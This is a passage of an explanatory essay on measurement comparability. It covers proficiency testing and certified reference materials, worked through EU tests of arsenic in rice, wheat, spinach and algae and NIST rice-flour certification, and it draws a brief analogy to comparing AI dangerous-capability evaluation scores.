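# Interlaboratory proficiency testing and certified reference materials, and what AI hazard evaluators could take from them

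## How laboratories show that their results can be compared

In proficiency testing, an organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories, each laboratory measures it, and the organiser scores the results against criteria fixed in advance. A laboratory can also check itself by buying a certified reference material, whose composition someone else has already established, and comparing its own measurement with the certificate. Food inspectors, hospitals and forensic services depend on both methods. Laboratories need these checks because two competent laboratories can measure the same thing, state their uncertainties honestly, and still disagree by more than those uncertainties allow. Groups that test AI models for dangerous capabilities have a version of this problem.

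### Two measurements of a steel rod

Metrology, the science of measurement, has a precise vocabulary for such disagreements. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology maintains it on behalf of eight international organisations. The third edition (JCGM, 2012) uses a steel rod to illustrate one of its points, and the same rod can illustrate most of the others with some invented figures.

Suppose the rod is about a metre long. Laboratory A measures it in a room at 20 °C and reports 1000.002 mm. Laboratory B measures it at 23 °C and reports 1000.041 mm. Each gives a standard uncertainty of 0.005 mm, meaning the standard deviation of the values it considers plausible. To judge whether the results agree, one compares the gap between them with the uncertainty of that gap. The squares of independent uncertainties add, so the uncertainty of the gap is √(0.005² + 0.005²), or about 0.007 mm. The gap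 is 0.039 mm, which is more than five times its uncertainty. A common limit is two times. JCGM calls results "compatible" when the gap is within the chosen multiple of its uncertainty. When it isn't, either a measurement was wrong, which includes stating too small an uncertainty, or the quantity itself changed between the two measurements.

Here the two laboratories measured different quantities, because the rod was three degrees warmer at B than at A. Steel expands by roughly 0.012 mm per metre for each degree, so the difference in temperature added 0.036 mm to B's figure. Subtracting that gives 1000.005 mm, which is 0.003 mm from A's figure and well inside the limit. Both laboratories had read their instruments correctly, but each reported its result as the length of the rod without accounting for the temperature.

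The remedy is to specify the measurand, the quantity a measurement is meant to determine, precisely enough that two laboratories mean the same thing by it. In this case it is the length of the rod at 20 °C. If the definition omits the temperature, a better instrument doesn't help, because rooms between 18 and 25 °C would give correct lengths spread over 0.084 mm. JCGM calls the uncertainty that comes from a loose definition "definitional uncertainty", and it is the practical minimum for any measurement of that measurand. Naming a substance such as cholesterol doesn't specify a measurand either, because a measurand must be a quantity, such as the concentration of cholesterol in a given serum.

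Error is the measured value minus a reference value. If a national measurement institute had put the rod at 1000.003 mm at 20 °C, then B's original error was 0.038 mm. Of this, 0.036 mm came from the warm room and would recur at every attempt (systematic error), and the remaining 0.002 mm may have been chance (random error). Usually no reference value is available, so the error is unknown, but a laboratory can always state its measurement uncertainty, the range of values that could reasonably be attributed to the measurand given what is known. Because this range depends on what is known, an honestly stated uncertainty can still be too small, as B's 0.005 mm was for the rod at 20 °C, although it was right for the rod as it lay on the bench.

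Metrologists have not settled how to define uncertainty. A proposal for the fourth edition of the vocabulary would define it as the "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement". JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) reports that about 900 people attended a webinar on the idea in July 2025. Of the 450 or so who gave an opinion, two thirds were in favour, but half also wanted more justification. The working group on vocabulary returned to the older, mathematical definition, a parameter describing how widely the plausible values are dispersed. The draft fourth edition, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), went out for a vote in April 2026. The choice of definition makes no practical difference for the rod.

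If B measures the rod ten times in one afternoon, with the same operator, instrument and room, the readings might scatter by 0.002 mm. This spread within one laboratory under unchanged conditions is called repeatability. Good repeatability would not have revealed B's error, since all ten readings would be too long by the same 0.036 mm. If ten laboratories measured the rod with their own staff, instruments and rooms, the scatter might be 0.015 mm. This spread between laboratories is called reproducibility, and it is the figure that matters to a customer comparing reports from two of them. When it is much larger than the repeatability, something differs between the laboratories that none of them can detect by repeating its own measurements.

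The last basic term is traceability, which means that an unbroken chain of calibrations links a result to a stated reference, with an uncertainty given for each step. B checks its instrument against steel gauge blocks. A calibration laboratory has compared those blocks with a national institute's standard, which the institute has tied to the definition of the metre. Uncertainty grows at each step, perhaps from 0.0001 mm at the institute to 0.001 mm for the blocks and 0.005 mm for B. Results traceable to the same reference are comparable in JCGM's sense, even if they differ greatly in size. JCGM's example is the distance to the Moon and the distance from Paris to London, both in metres. Comparable results can still disagree. B's chain of calibrations was intact when it reported a length that A could not confirm. Traceability doesn't rule out mistakes, and the surest way to find this kind is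 to have someone else measure the same rod.

### Reasons for sending round the same sample

An interlaboratory comparison, or round robin, is a study in which several laboratories measure the same or similar items. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2023), an international standard better known as ISO/IEC 17043, classifies these studies by purpose. For each type, it helps to ask what the organiser already trusts and what is in question.

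A collaborative trial tests the method rather than the laboratories. The organiser picks laboratories already known to be competent, has them all follow one written procedure, and attributes the scatter in their results to the procedure. If ten good laboratories follow the same instructions for measuring a rod and their results end up 0.03 mm apart, the instructions need work, perhaps because they don't specify the temperature.

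A proficiency test (PT) evaluates the laboratories themselves. Every participant receives the same PT item, the organiser gives the item an assigned value, and each participant's result receives a score based on pre-established criteria, often its distance from that value. A bad score prompts a search for the cause, which might be a faulty calibration or a badly trained analyst. ISO/IEC also lists checking laboratories' claimed uncertainties as a use of PT. The scores can depend heavily on how the organiser obtains the assigned value. Some organisers derive it from the participants' own results, as a "consensus value". If eight of ten laboratories measured the rod at 23 °C without correcting for the temperature, the median would be about 0.036 mm too long and the two careful laboratories would get the worst scores.

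The third purpose is to assign a value to a material. Several laboratories measure it, and their combined results become the value on its certificate. Both the laboratories and their methods have to be trustworthy beforehand, because later users will check their own measurements against that value. ISO/IEC does not usually apply the term "proficiency testing" to value assignment, collaborative trials, or the comparisons that national measurement institutes run among themselves, because all three require competence to be established in advance. If a study combines an untried method with untried laboratories and the results scatter widely, nobody can tell whether the method or the laboratories caused it.

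A reference material is homogeneous and stable enough for its intended use, but it need not have an assigned value. A certified reference material (CRM) also has a certificate from an authoritative body, which gives a certified value, its uncertainty and a statement of traceability. JCGM gives two lots of human serum as examples. One has no assigned cholesterol value, and a laboratory can measure it every week to see whether its results drift. The other has a certified cholesterol concentration, so the laboratory can also check its results for bias. A laboratory cannot use the same material for both calibration and quality control in one measurement, because an instrument adjusted to match the certified value will agree with it when checked against that material.

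### The standards, and who checks whom

A family of standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), some of them joint with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), sets out what each kind of organisation has to do, so that customers don't each have to investigate every laboratory.

| Standard | What it governs |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025:2017 | Testing and calibration laboratories |
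| ISO/IEC 17043:2023 | PT providers, the organisations that run proficiency tests |
| ISO 17034:2016 | Producers of reference materials |
| ISO 13528:2022 | Statistical methods for proficiency testing |
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies |

Accreditation links these practices. ILAC, the body that long coordinated laboratory accreditation internationally, describes it as an independent evaluation of an organisation's competence and impartiality against a recognised standard. For example, UKAS, the British accreditation body, has accredited the company LGC as a reference material producer under ISO 17034. The work is quite routine. PJLA's *ISO/IEC 17043:2023 Working Document* (2023), a checklist from an American accreditation body, takes an assessor through the standard clause by clause, with one column for yes or no and another for the evidence. It forbids assessors to recommend specific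 fixes for faults they find, since that would give them a conflict of interest.

A food-testing laboratory accredited under ISO/IEC 17025 must, among other things, compare its results with those of other laboratories where it can, usually through proficiency tests. The provider of those tests may itself be accredited under ISO/IEC 17043, which refers the provider to ISO/IEC 17025 for any measurements it makes on the test items and to ISO 17034 where the items count as reference materials. Accreditation bodies evaluate one another under ISO/IEC 17011, so that a regulator in one country can accept a test report from another. Since 1 January 2026, a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation (2026), has run this mutual recognition worldwide. It replaced both ILAC and its sister body for certification, and existing accreditations stay valid through the changeover. Accreditation covers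 a defined scope of work, and it is evidence about the laboratory more than about any single result, since an accredited laboratory can still make mistakes.

The 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 17043 replaced the 2010 edition. Middlebrook (2023) described the changes for Eurachem, a European network for analytical chemistry, in *ISO/IEC 17043:2023*. The standard's title now refers to the competence of proficiency testing providers rather than to proficiency testing in general, and its structure follows ISO/IEC 17025. It now cites ISO/IEC 17025 and ISO 17034 as binding requirements, has a separate clause on impartiality, and addresses inspection and sampling as well as measurement. When participants can choose their method, they must now give details of the one they used, and the provider must have a procedure for handling results from different methods. When designing a scheme, the provider must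 now also decide whether participants report their uncertainties and how the evaluation will take those into account.

Other requirements became looser. By Middlebrook's account, a provider no longer has to document its reasons for using a consensus value as the assigned value, though it must still estimate that value's uncertainty. It also no longer has to pick items at random when checking that they are alike. The rule that PT items should resemble the samples laboratories normally see has moved into a note, which in ISO practice is guidance, not an obligation. That last change seems a pity, because a laboratory can do well on an artificial sample and badly on a real one. The new edition leaves more to the provider's judgement of risk, so readers of a provider's reports have more reason to ask how it judged that risk.

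The definitions used in proficiency testing are not limited to chemistry, so they carry over broadly to AI evaluation. ISO/IEC counts any organisation as a laboratory if it provides information about items based on experimental observation, and a proficiency testing item may be an image or a data set as well as a jar of powder.

### Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities

An AI hazard evaluator is a company team, government institute or independent body that tests AI models for capabilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping somebody make a biological weapon. It can't let the harm happen in order to measure it, so it chooses a task set, a collection of problems that stand in for the harm, such as a hundred programs that each have a security flaw to exploit. It then draws out what the model can do through prompts, tools, computing budget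 or further training, which is called elicitation. For longer tasks it also needs a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and runs it in a loop, so that the model can try a command, read the output and try something else. Finally, the evaluator scores the results. A short script can check whether the model got hold of a hidden password, but a written plan for a laboratory procedure needs an expert, or another AI model, to grade it using a marking guide. The result is often a single figure, such as the share of tasks solved, which the evaluator compares with some level of concern.

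Suppose one developer reports that its model solved 60 of 100 hacking tasks, and another reports 40 of 100 on its own task set. The first model is not necessarily more dangerous, because the second set may be harder, or the second developer may have allowed one attempt at each task where the first allowed ten. Anyone who knew the two temperatures could convert one measurement of the steel rod into the other, but task sets have no coefficient of expansion. The closest substitute would be to run the same models on both sets. Until somebody does, the two scores have no common reference, and it makes little sense to ask whether they agree. Teams may also use different terms. One conclusion of a workshop on AI held by JCGM's working group on uncertainty in November 2025 was that metrologists and AI researchers need a shared terminology. A low score is also ambiguous in a way that the rod's length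 was not, because the model may lack the ability or the evaluator may have failed to draw it out.

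## A proficiency test from start to finish, on arsenic in rice

In 2009, European food laboratories had a milder form of the AI developers' problem. They could all measure the same rice, but chemists disagreed about whether different methods of measuring its inorganic arsenic gave the same quantity.

Inorganic arsenic causes cancer. Organic arsenic, in which the arsenic is bound to carbon, is less toxic, and the main form in fish is harmless, so total arsenic is a poor guide to the danger. To measure only the inorganic part, a laboratory has to extract it from the food without turning one form of arsenic into another. Many procedures for this existed, but the only European standard method was for seaweed. Some specialists argued that each procedure extracts a different share of the arsenic. If so, the inorganic arsenic in rice is a method-defined measurand, a quantity defined only by reference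 to a prescribed procedure, and a legal limit would have to specify the procedure as well as the number.

The European Commission's health directorate was considering whether to regulate arsenic in rice, and it asked the EU's reference laboratory for heavy metals in food, in Geel, Belgium, how well laboratories could measure it. The reference laboratory organised a proficiency test called IMEP-107. Its staff published a full account, including every participant's figures (de la Calle, Linsinger and colleagues, 2010, *IMEP-107*).

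### Twenty kilograms of supermarket rice

The University of Aberdeen bought 20 kg of rice in a supermarket and checked its arsenic content. The organisers in Geel took 10 kg, ground it at temperatures between −196 and −100 °C, mixed the powder for half an hour and filled 228 bottles with 20 g each. They set aside 31 bottles to check that the bottles were alike and that the arsenic would stay unchanged for the six weeks until the deadline. They sent invitations in late October 2009 and the bottles in the first half of December. Any laboratory in the world could join, and 103 from 35 countries registered.

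Each participant received one bottle and a letter of instructions. The organisers asked each laboratory to make two or three independent measurements by its routine method and report them with their mean and its uncertainty, in the form it would use for a customer. They also asked for results per kilogram of dry rice and explained how to find the water content, which was about 14%. Specifying dry rice defined the quantity to be measured, as stating the temperature did for the steel rod. Nine laboratories did not correct for water, so their results were too low, and one of them missed a satisfactory score for total arsenic as a result.

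Ninety-eight laboratories reported total arsenic. The report's summary and the journal article that followed, *Does the determination of inorganic arsenic in rice depend on the method?* (2011), give 32 laboratories for inorganic arsenic, but the report's closing abstract gives 30. Four of the 32 reported only "less than" some value or "not detected", which left 28 results to score. Only 8 participants said they routinely analysed inorganic arsenic in rice, while 70 said they did not.

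The laboratories used very different procedures. Some extracted the arsenic with water, others with acids, a strong base, methanol, or enzymes that break down starch and protein. Several dissolved the rice in concentrated hydrochloric acid and drew the inorganic arsenic out with chloroform. About half then separated the arsenic compounds by liquid chromatography and detected the arsenic with a mass spectrometer. Most of the others turned the arsenic into a gas and measured how much light it absorbed. If the sceptics were right, the results should have fallen into separate groups according to procedure.

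### Where the assigned value came from

The organisers needed an assigned value, written x_pt, to score the participants against. They asked a group of expert laboratories to measure the same rice by whatever method each preferred. Six measured inorganic arsenic and got between 0.097 and 0.120 milligrams per kilogram (mg/kg). The mean, 0.107 mg/kg, became the assigned value for inorganic arsenic. A seventh, the Belgian nuclear research centre, contributed only to the value for total arsenic, 0.172 mg/kg, because its method can't tell one arsenic compound from another. It irradiated the rice for seven hours and measured the gamma rays that the arsenic then gave off.

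The assigned value has its own uncertainty. The six expert means had a standard deviation of 0.009 mg/kg, and dividing by √6 gives 0.004 for the uncertainty of their average. The organisers added 0.002 for possible differences between bottles and 0.005, the largest of the three components, for possible change during storage. Since the squares add, the standard uncertainty is √(0.004² + 0.002² + 0.005²), or about 0.007 mg/kg. Multiplying it by a coverage factor, usually 2, gives the expanded uncertainty. The true value should lie within that distance of the assigned value about 95% of the time. The full statement was 0.107 ± 0.014 mg/kg.

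Asking experts is only one way to set the value, and *The International Harmonized Protocol for the proficiency testing of analytical chemistry laboratories* (Thompson, Ellison and Wood, 2006) describes others. An organiser can send out a certified reference material and use the value on its certificate, which is quick and makes the value traceable. But these materials are expensive in quantity, and participants may recognise one and look up the answer. Expert laboratories can catch one another's gross errors, but getting a usefully small uncertainty from them takes about as much work as certifying a material.

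Organisers most often set the assigned value by consensus of the participants, because this costs almost nothing. They take the median or a robust mean, an average that gives less weight to results far from the rest. This would have worked in IMEP-107, where the median of the 28 results for inorganic arsenic is 0.106 mg/kg, almost exactly the value the experts found. The ordinary mean is higher, at 0.114 mg/kg, because two laboratories reported nearly three times the assigned value.

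Thompson and colleagues say that consensus values are usually close to independent ones, although a bias that most participants share, like the warm rooms in the rod example, would shift the consensus. They also consider a consensus of fewer than about 15 laboratories undesirably uncertain. Kuselman and Fajgelj (2010), in the *IUPAC/CITAC Guide*, advise schemes with fewer than 30 participants to rely on certified reference materials.

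### How large an error to accept

The organiser also has to decide how far from the assigned value a result may reasonably fall. This is expressed as the standard deviation for proficiency assessment (σ_pt). For IMEP-107, an advisory board set σ_pt at 15% of the assigned value, or 0.016 mg/kg for inorganic arsenic, based on earlier tests and what laboratories in the field could achieve.

Thompson and colleagues prefer to base σ_pt on what the results are for. A smaller uncertainty costs more to obtain and a larger one leads to more wrong decisions, so σ_pt should be set where the combined cost is lowest. In practice an advisory committee usually sets it by professional judgement, and sometimes a law fixes the figure. If σ_pt only reflects how laboratories currently perform, the scores identify those that are out of line with the others, but the whole group may still be too inaccurate for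 its customers. Thompson and colleagues object even more strongly to schemes that calculate σ_pt from the spread of results in the same round, because about 95% of participants then pass every time. For example, a robust estimate of the standard deviation of the 28 results for inorganic arsenic is about 0.03 mg/kg, nearly twice the board's figure. With that as σ_pt, the same measurements would have given 25 laboratories satisfactory scores instead of 21.

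Another source for σ_pt is the Horwitz curve, an empirical rule about how well laboratories agree. William Horwitz and colleagues proposed it in 1980, and according to AgroParisTech's *The Horwitz equation*, they worked from comparisons of laboratories measuring mould toxins. In the notation used here it is

σ = 0.02 × c^0.8495

where c is the concentration as a fraction of the whole by mass, so that a pure substance has c = 1 and 1 mg/kg is c = 0.000001. Dividing σ by c gives the relative spread. That is 2% for a pure substance and roughly doubles each time the concentration falls a hundredfold, to 4% at one part in a hundred, 8% at one in ten thousand and 16% at one in a million. LCGC Europe reports that the relationship still held after some 10,000 interlaboratory studies, which is remarkable for a formula that takes no account of the substance or the method.

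At 0.107 mg/kg the curve gives about 22%, or 0.024 mg/kg, so the board's 15% was considerably stricter. It was stricter still because participants in IMEP-107 used their own methods, whereas the studies Horwitz championed were collaborative trials with a single prescribed method, according to the Royal Society of Chemistry's *The amazing Horwitz function* (2004). However, the curve may be too lenient for traces. Thompson (2000), in *Recent trends in inter-laboratory precision at ppb and sub-ppb concentrations*, found that laboratories agreed better than the curve predicts below about 0.1 mg/kg, which is close to the level in the rice, and suggested using a constant relative spread there instead. Food analysts often use the curve to define acceptable agreement, although it began as a description of the agreement laboratories achieved.

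### One laboratory, three scores

All three common scores start from the same difference, the participant's result x minus the assigned value x_pt, and divide it by different things:

z = (x − x_pt) / σ_pt

ζ = (x − x_pt) / √(u(x)² + u(x_pt)²)

E_n = (x − x_pt) / √(U(x)² + U(x_pt)²)

u(x) is the standard uncertainty the participant states for its result, and u(x_pt) is the standard uncertainty of the assigned value. U(x) and U(x_pt) are the corresponding expanded uncertainties. The second score is called zeta. A z or zeta score is satisfactory between −2 and 2, unsatisfactory above 3 or below −3, and questionable otherwise. E_n has no questionable range, and a laboratory passes if its score is between −1 and 1.

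Laboratory 18 in IMEP-107 extracted its rice with a strong base. It measured inorganic arsenic twice, getting 0.080 and 0.079 mg/kg. It reported 0.0795 ± 0.008 mg/kg with a coverage factor of 2, so its standard uncertainty was 0.004 mg/kg. The reported result was 0.0275 mg/kg below the assigned value of 0.107 mg/kg. The organisers calculated z and zeta scores, and E_n can be calculated from the same figures.

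| Score | Divisor, mg/kg | Score of laboratory 18 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0.15 × 0.107 = 0.0161 | −1.7 | Satisfactory |
| zeta | √(0.004² + 0.007²) = 0.0081 | −3.4 | Unsatisfactory |
| E_n | √(0.008² + 0.014²) = 0.0161 | −1.7 | Unsatisfactory |

The divisors for z and E_n are almost equal here, so the two scores are the same number, but laboratory 18 passes on z and fails on E_n. Its result was 26% too low, which is within two σ_pt and so acceptable by the board's standard. But the laboratory had also claimed that its result was accurate to within 0.008 mg/kg, and the error was more than three times that. The result would have been good enough for a customer who wanted a rough figure, but it would have misled one who relied on the stated range, say in a lawsuit. E_n is half of zeta whenever both coverage factors are 2, so an E_n of 1 corresponds to a zeta of 2.

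A laboratory can improve its zeta and E_n scores by stating a larger uncertainty. Laboratory 103 reported 0.137 mg/kg with an uncertainty of 7 mg/kg, presumably because it had entered a percentage by mistake, and got a perfect zeta score of 0.0. To catch such cases, the organisers compared each laboratory's standard uncertainty with a plausible range, from the uncertainty of the assigned value (0.007 mg/kg) up to σ_pt (0.016 mg/kg). Laboratory 18's uncertainty of 0.004 mg/kg fell below this range and was probably an underestimate.

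De la Calle and colleagues call zeta the most relevant score because it covers every part of a measurement result. Thompson and colleagues advise organisers not to issue it without special reasons, since the organiser can't judge whether a stated uncertainty suits the laboratory's own customers. They do recommend reading it alongside z if someone calculates it, and Laboratory 18's results support doing so.

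The formula for z leaves out the uncertainty of the assigned value, x_pt, so a good laboratory can get a bad score if x_pt is poorly known. *Understanding PT performance assessment*, published by the analytical chemistry network Eurachem, recommends a modified score, z′, when the standard uncertainty of x_pt is more than 0.3σ_pt. For inorganic arsenic in IMEP-107 it was 0.44σ_pt. The divisor of z′ is √(σ_pt² + u(x_pt)²), which changes laboratory 18's score from −1.7 to −1.6. Thompson and colleagues reject z′ because it hides that the assigned value is not good enough. They would issue ordinary z-scores and label them provisional.

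### Whether the method mattered

The z-scores were satisfactory for 77% of laboratories for total arsenic and 75% for inorganic arsenic. The zeta scores were satisfactory for only 59% and 57%, so many laboratories came close enough to the assigned value but understated their uncertainty. Inorganic arsenic is harder to measure, but the minority of laboratories that attempted it did about as well as laboratories did on total arsenic.

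De la Calle and colleagues looked for clusters of results linked to particular procedures and found none. Their main conclusion was that the measured concentration of inorganic arsenic in rice does not depend on the method. They thought it quite unlikely that so many different procedures would agree by chance. The later article concluded from this that analytical concerns were no reason to postpone a legal limit.

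The experts' results are the better evidence for this conclusion. Six laboratories using five ways of treating the sample all came within about 12% of their common mean, and they agreed better on inorganic arsenic than on total arsenic. The participants' results are weaker evidence because they varied ninefold, from 0.031 to 0.29 mg/kg, and with 28 results spread over so many procedures, a moderate bias in one of them could easily have gone unnoticed. All the evidence also comes from the same rice. The conclusion means that there is one quantity to find, so a laboratory that gets a different number has made an error and can't say that it measured something else. Some procedures may still work better than others.

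### A legal limit and a second rice

The EU adopted limits for inorganic arsenic in rice in June 2015, and they applied from January 2016. The limits ranged from 0.10 to 0.3 mg/kg, depending on the product (Llorente-Mirandes, Rubio and López-Sánchez, *Inorganic arsenic determination in food*). The limit for ordinary white rice at that time was 0.20 mg/kg. Because the law set no limit for total arsenic, official laboratories now had to measure inorganic arsenic, which is harder than measuring the total.

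In March 2016 the Geel institute tested them again. *Determination of total and inorganic arsenic in rice* (Cordeiro, Cizek-Stroh and de la Calle, 2016) describes this test, IRMM-PT-43, which was open only to national reference laboratories and official control laboratories. Fifty-three laboratories registered, and 7 of them reported no results. The organisers rebottled and relabelled a certified rice flour from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and took the assigned values from its certificate: 0.285 ± 0.014 mg/kg for total arsenic and 0.092 ± 0.010 mg/kg for inorganic arsenic. They kept σ_pt at 15%.

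The z-scores were satisfactory for 91% of the laboratories on total arsenic but only 55% on inorganic arsenic. Of the 17 that fell short on inorganic arsenic, 16 reported too much of it. Accreditation made little difference. Going by the report's tables, 12 of the 21 scored laboratories accredited for inorganic arsenic had satisfactory scores for it, compared with 9 of the other 17. Practice may have mattered more, since 12 of the 17 laboratories that fell short had never done this analysis or did at most 50 samples a year.

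Cordeiro and colleagues suspected that some laboratories had converted organic arsenic into inorganic arsenic while preparing the sample. Nine laboratories had used dry ashing, which involves heating the flour to about 400–500 °C, and only four of them scored satisfactorily. IMEP-107 had not revealed this dependence on method, perhaps because the two rices differed in composition. The American flour contained 0.180 mg/kg of one organic compound, dimethylarsinic acid, about twice its inorganic arsenic. If a laboratory converted a fifth of that, its result would be 0.036 mg/kg too high and its z-score would be 2.6. The supermarket rice had only about 0.065 mg/kg of organic arsenic in total. Converting a fifth of that would have added 0.013 mg/kg, giving a z-score of 0.8, too low to draw attention to the error.

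L32, a control laboratory, was the opposite case to laboratory 18. It used dry ashing and reported 0.16 ± 0.1 mg/kg. Its z-score of 4.9 was unsatisfactory, but its zeta score was 1.35 and its E_n works out at about 0.7, both acceptable. The result was far from the assigned value, but the laboratory had stated an uncertainty large enough to cover the error. That uncertainty gave a range of 0.06 to 0.26 mg/kg, so the result could not show whether the rice was within the limit of 0.20 mg/kg.

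The organisers asked the participants directly whether the rice complied with the law. It did, with less than half the permitted amount. Forty-one laboratories gave a clear answer, and eight got it wrong. Two of the eight had results for inorganic arsenic that were far too high, at 0.24 and 0.28 mg/kg. Three others had reported only total arsenic, for which there was no limit, and still judged the rice non-compliant. One laboratory reported 0.124 mg/kg, noted that this was within the limit for rice, and said it would reject the flour if it were meant for infant food. The z-scores are a poor guide to these errors. A laboratory that found 0.163 mg/kg got a z-score of 5.1, but its figure was still under the limit. If the rice had contained 0.19 mg/kg, a much smaller error could have changed the verdict.

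### Wheat, spinach and algae

Before the limits came in, the Commission asked whether the good result for rice would hold for other foods. In May 2011 the Geel laboratory sent out wheat, powdered spinach and dried algae for a new test. *IMEP-112* (De la Calle, Baer and colleagues, 2011) reports that 65 laboratories returned results. The share of satisfactory z-scores for total arsenic was between 74% and 84% in all three materials, but for inorganic arsenic the share differed sharply between them.

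| Material | Total arsenic, mg/kg | Inorganic arsenic, mg/kg | σ_pt for inorganic arsenic | Satisfactory z-scores for inorganic arsenic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 0.177 | 0.169 | 15% | 23 of 40 |
| Spinach | 0.068 | 0.054 | 25% | 23 of 30 |
| Algae | 58.3 | 0.188 | 22% | 6 of 38 |

A procedure for measuring arsenic in rice may not work for wheat, even though the grains look similar. In rice, hydrogen peroxide only converts one inorganic form of arsenic into another before detection, but in wheat it also helps break down the grain. A laboratory that adds it after heating the wheat, or leaves it out, may therefore extract too little arsenic. Several of the laboratories with low results had left it out, although some others did so without getting low results. One of the seven expert laboratories added it late, and its wheat results disagreed with those of the other six. The organisers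 excluded that laboratory's wheat results when they calculated the assigned value.

They had a plausible chemical reason for removing this procedure, but its removal weakens one of their conclusions, which was again that the inorganic arsenic measured in these foods does not depend on the method. Agreement among the remaining procedures is weaker evidence for that when the organiser has removed one that disagreed.

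Spinach had the highest pass rate, but also the most lenient σ_pt, at 25%. The organisers chose that value because the concentration was very low and the experts had found it hard to measure, with results ranging from 0.034 to 0.075 mg/kg. If σ_pt had been 15%, as for wheat, three of the seven experts would not have scored satisfactorily. Pass rates for two materials can be compared only if the criteria are comparable, so the 77% for spinach and the 58% for wheat don't show which food is easier to analyse.

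The algae were difficult because inorganic arsenic made up only about 0.3% of their arsenic. A laboratory that counted 1% of the organic arsenic as inorganic would add nearly 0.6 mg/kg to its result, three times the amount it was trying to measure. Twenty-six laboratories reported results above the acceptable range, even allowing for their stated uncertainties. Nine had followed published standards. Three used the European standard written specifically for seaweed, and six used a Chinese standard for foods. None of the nine scored satisfactorily, and seven reported between 5 and 46 mg/kg, or roughly 27 to 245 times the assigned value. De la Calle and colleagues caution that nine laboratories are too few for a final judgement on the standards.

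A participant consensus would have been badly wrong here. Of the 38 results, 26 were above the acceptable range, so the median was too. Judged against that median, the six laboratories with satisfactory results would have appeared to find too little arsenic. The organisers avoided this by asking expert laboratories, though only five of the seven gave a usable value. One of the other two was the laboratory that had gone wrong on wheat. The other reported only that the algae contained less than 0.100 mg/kg, about half of what the remaining five found.

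## How a certified reference material is made, and what happens when it changes

The 2016 rice test used flour that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had already certified as Standard Reference Material (SRM) 1568b, so the organisers did not need a panel of expert laboratories. Anyone who relies on such a certificate assumes that all the bottles contain the same flour, that the flour doesn't change in storage, and that the certified value is right. ISO 17034 requires a producer of reference materials to have evidence for each assumption. ISO 33405, which replaced ISO Guide 35 in 2024, explains how to get that evidence.

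### Preparing the flour

NIST's certificate, *Standard Reference Material 1568b Rice Flour*, describes how NIST made the material from flour left over from the previous version, SRM 1568a, which dates from 1988. The flour came from long-grain rice grown in Arkansas, and NIST had ground it to pass through a sieve with 0.425 mm holes. For the new version, NIST dried the flour for 24 hours at 101 °C and blended it again in a ceramic-lined cone. A contractor irradiated it with cobalt-60, which kills insects and microbes. NIST then put 50 g into each amber bottle through a Teflon-lined hopper and sealed each bottle in an aluminised bag. Ceramic and Teflon suit a material that laboratories will test for traces of metal.

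For the next version, SRM 1568c, NIST bought 88 kg of brown rice flour from three vendors and filled 1,723 bottles (Wood, Barber and colleagues, 2022, *Certification of Standard Reference Material 1568c Rice Flour*). The report gives results for individual bottles, which the SRM 1568b certificate does not, so it is the better source for the calculations.

### Whether the bottles differ

NIST can open only a few bottles, but the certificate has to hold for all the others. To test homogeneity, a producer takes bottles from across the filling sequence, measures at least two portions from each, and checks whether portions from different bottles differ more than portions from the same bottle.

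For arsenic in SRM 1568c, NIST measured two portions from each of ten bottles by neutron activation, the technique the Belgian nuclear centre had used in IMEP-107. Portions from the same bottle varied with a standard deviation of 0.0084 mg/kg. If all the bottles were identical, the averages of two portions would still have a standard deviation of about 0.0084/√2, or 0.0060 mg/kg. The ten bottle averages had a standard deviation of only 0.0045 mg/kg, so there was no sign of a difference between bottles.

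It would be too optimistic to conclude that the difference is zero, since the scatter of the measurements could hide a small one. Producers commonly use a formula to estimate how much it could hide:

u_bb = (s_within / √n) × (2/ν)^(1/4)

Here u_bb is the standard uncertainty due to differences between bottles, s_within is the standard deviation within a bottle, n is the number of portions per bottle, and ν is the degrees of freedom of s_within, which is ten. The result is 0.0060 × 0.67, or 0.004 mg/kg, about 1% of the arsenic in the flour.

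NIST also tested twelve bottles with a mass spectrometer, and those results were far more scattered. Two portions from one bottle gave 0.391 and 0.209 mg/kg. For these results, the same formula gives about 0.03 mg/kg, so a real difference of 8% between bottles could have gone unnoticed. A homogeneity test needs a method with good repeatability but not necessarily an accurate one, because a constant bias affects every bottle equally.

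A batch can be homogeneous for one substance and not for another. The same 1,723 bottles that seem uniform in arsenic gave aluminium results from 1.6 to 6.7 mg/kg, and NIST's *Standard Reference Material 1568c Rice Flour* (2026), the current certificate, lists aluminium only as a non-certified value. Lead was unevenly distributed in SRM 1568b, so NIST added a component for this to the uncertainty of the lead value and gave lead a lower status than the certified elements. The 2013 certificate also included a sodium value, but NIST withdrew it in 2021 because the sodium turned out to be unevenly distributed too.

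Homogeneity also depends on how much flour a laboratory takes. An unusual grain can affect the result more in a small portion than in a large one, so the certificate of SRM 1568c specifies a minimum portion of 0.25 g for total arsenic and 0.5 g for inorganic arsenic.

### Whether the material lasts

The producer must also show that the material stays stable during storage and shipping. One design keeps bottles at several temperatures for different lengths of time, moves them to a temperature cold enough to halt any change, and measures them all together at the end. Measuring them on one day keeps instrument drift from being mistaken for a change in the material. Warm storage imitates shipping in hot weather and can also speed up slow changes. Romsos, Kline and colleagues (2018), in *Certification of Standard Reference Material 2372a Human DNA Quantitation Standard*, kept tubes of a DNA standard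 at 4, 22 and 37 °C and measured them over eight weeks.

The producer fits a line to the results over time. Even if the slope is indistinguishable from zero, it has a standard error, which the producer multiplies by the intended shelf life to get the uncertainty for stability. In an invented example, a standard error of 0.0001 mg/kg per month and a shelf life of 36 months give an uncertainty for stability of 0.0036 mg/kg. A producer who wants a longer shelf life must therefore accept a larger uncertainty or run a longer study.

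Arsenic is an element and can't decay in a dry flour, though one arsenic compound might turn into another. NIST also had years of experience with this material. It judged some measurements of SRM 1568a still valid and used only those for the cadmium and mercury values on the SRM 1568b certificate. When Wood and colleagues ran SRM 1568b as a control while working on its successor, the results agreed with its certificate.

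### The value and its uncertainty

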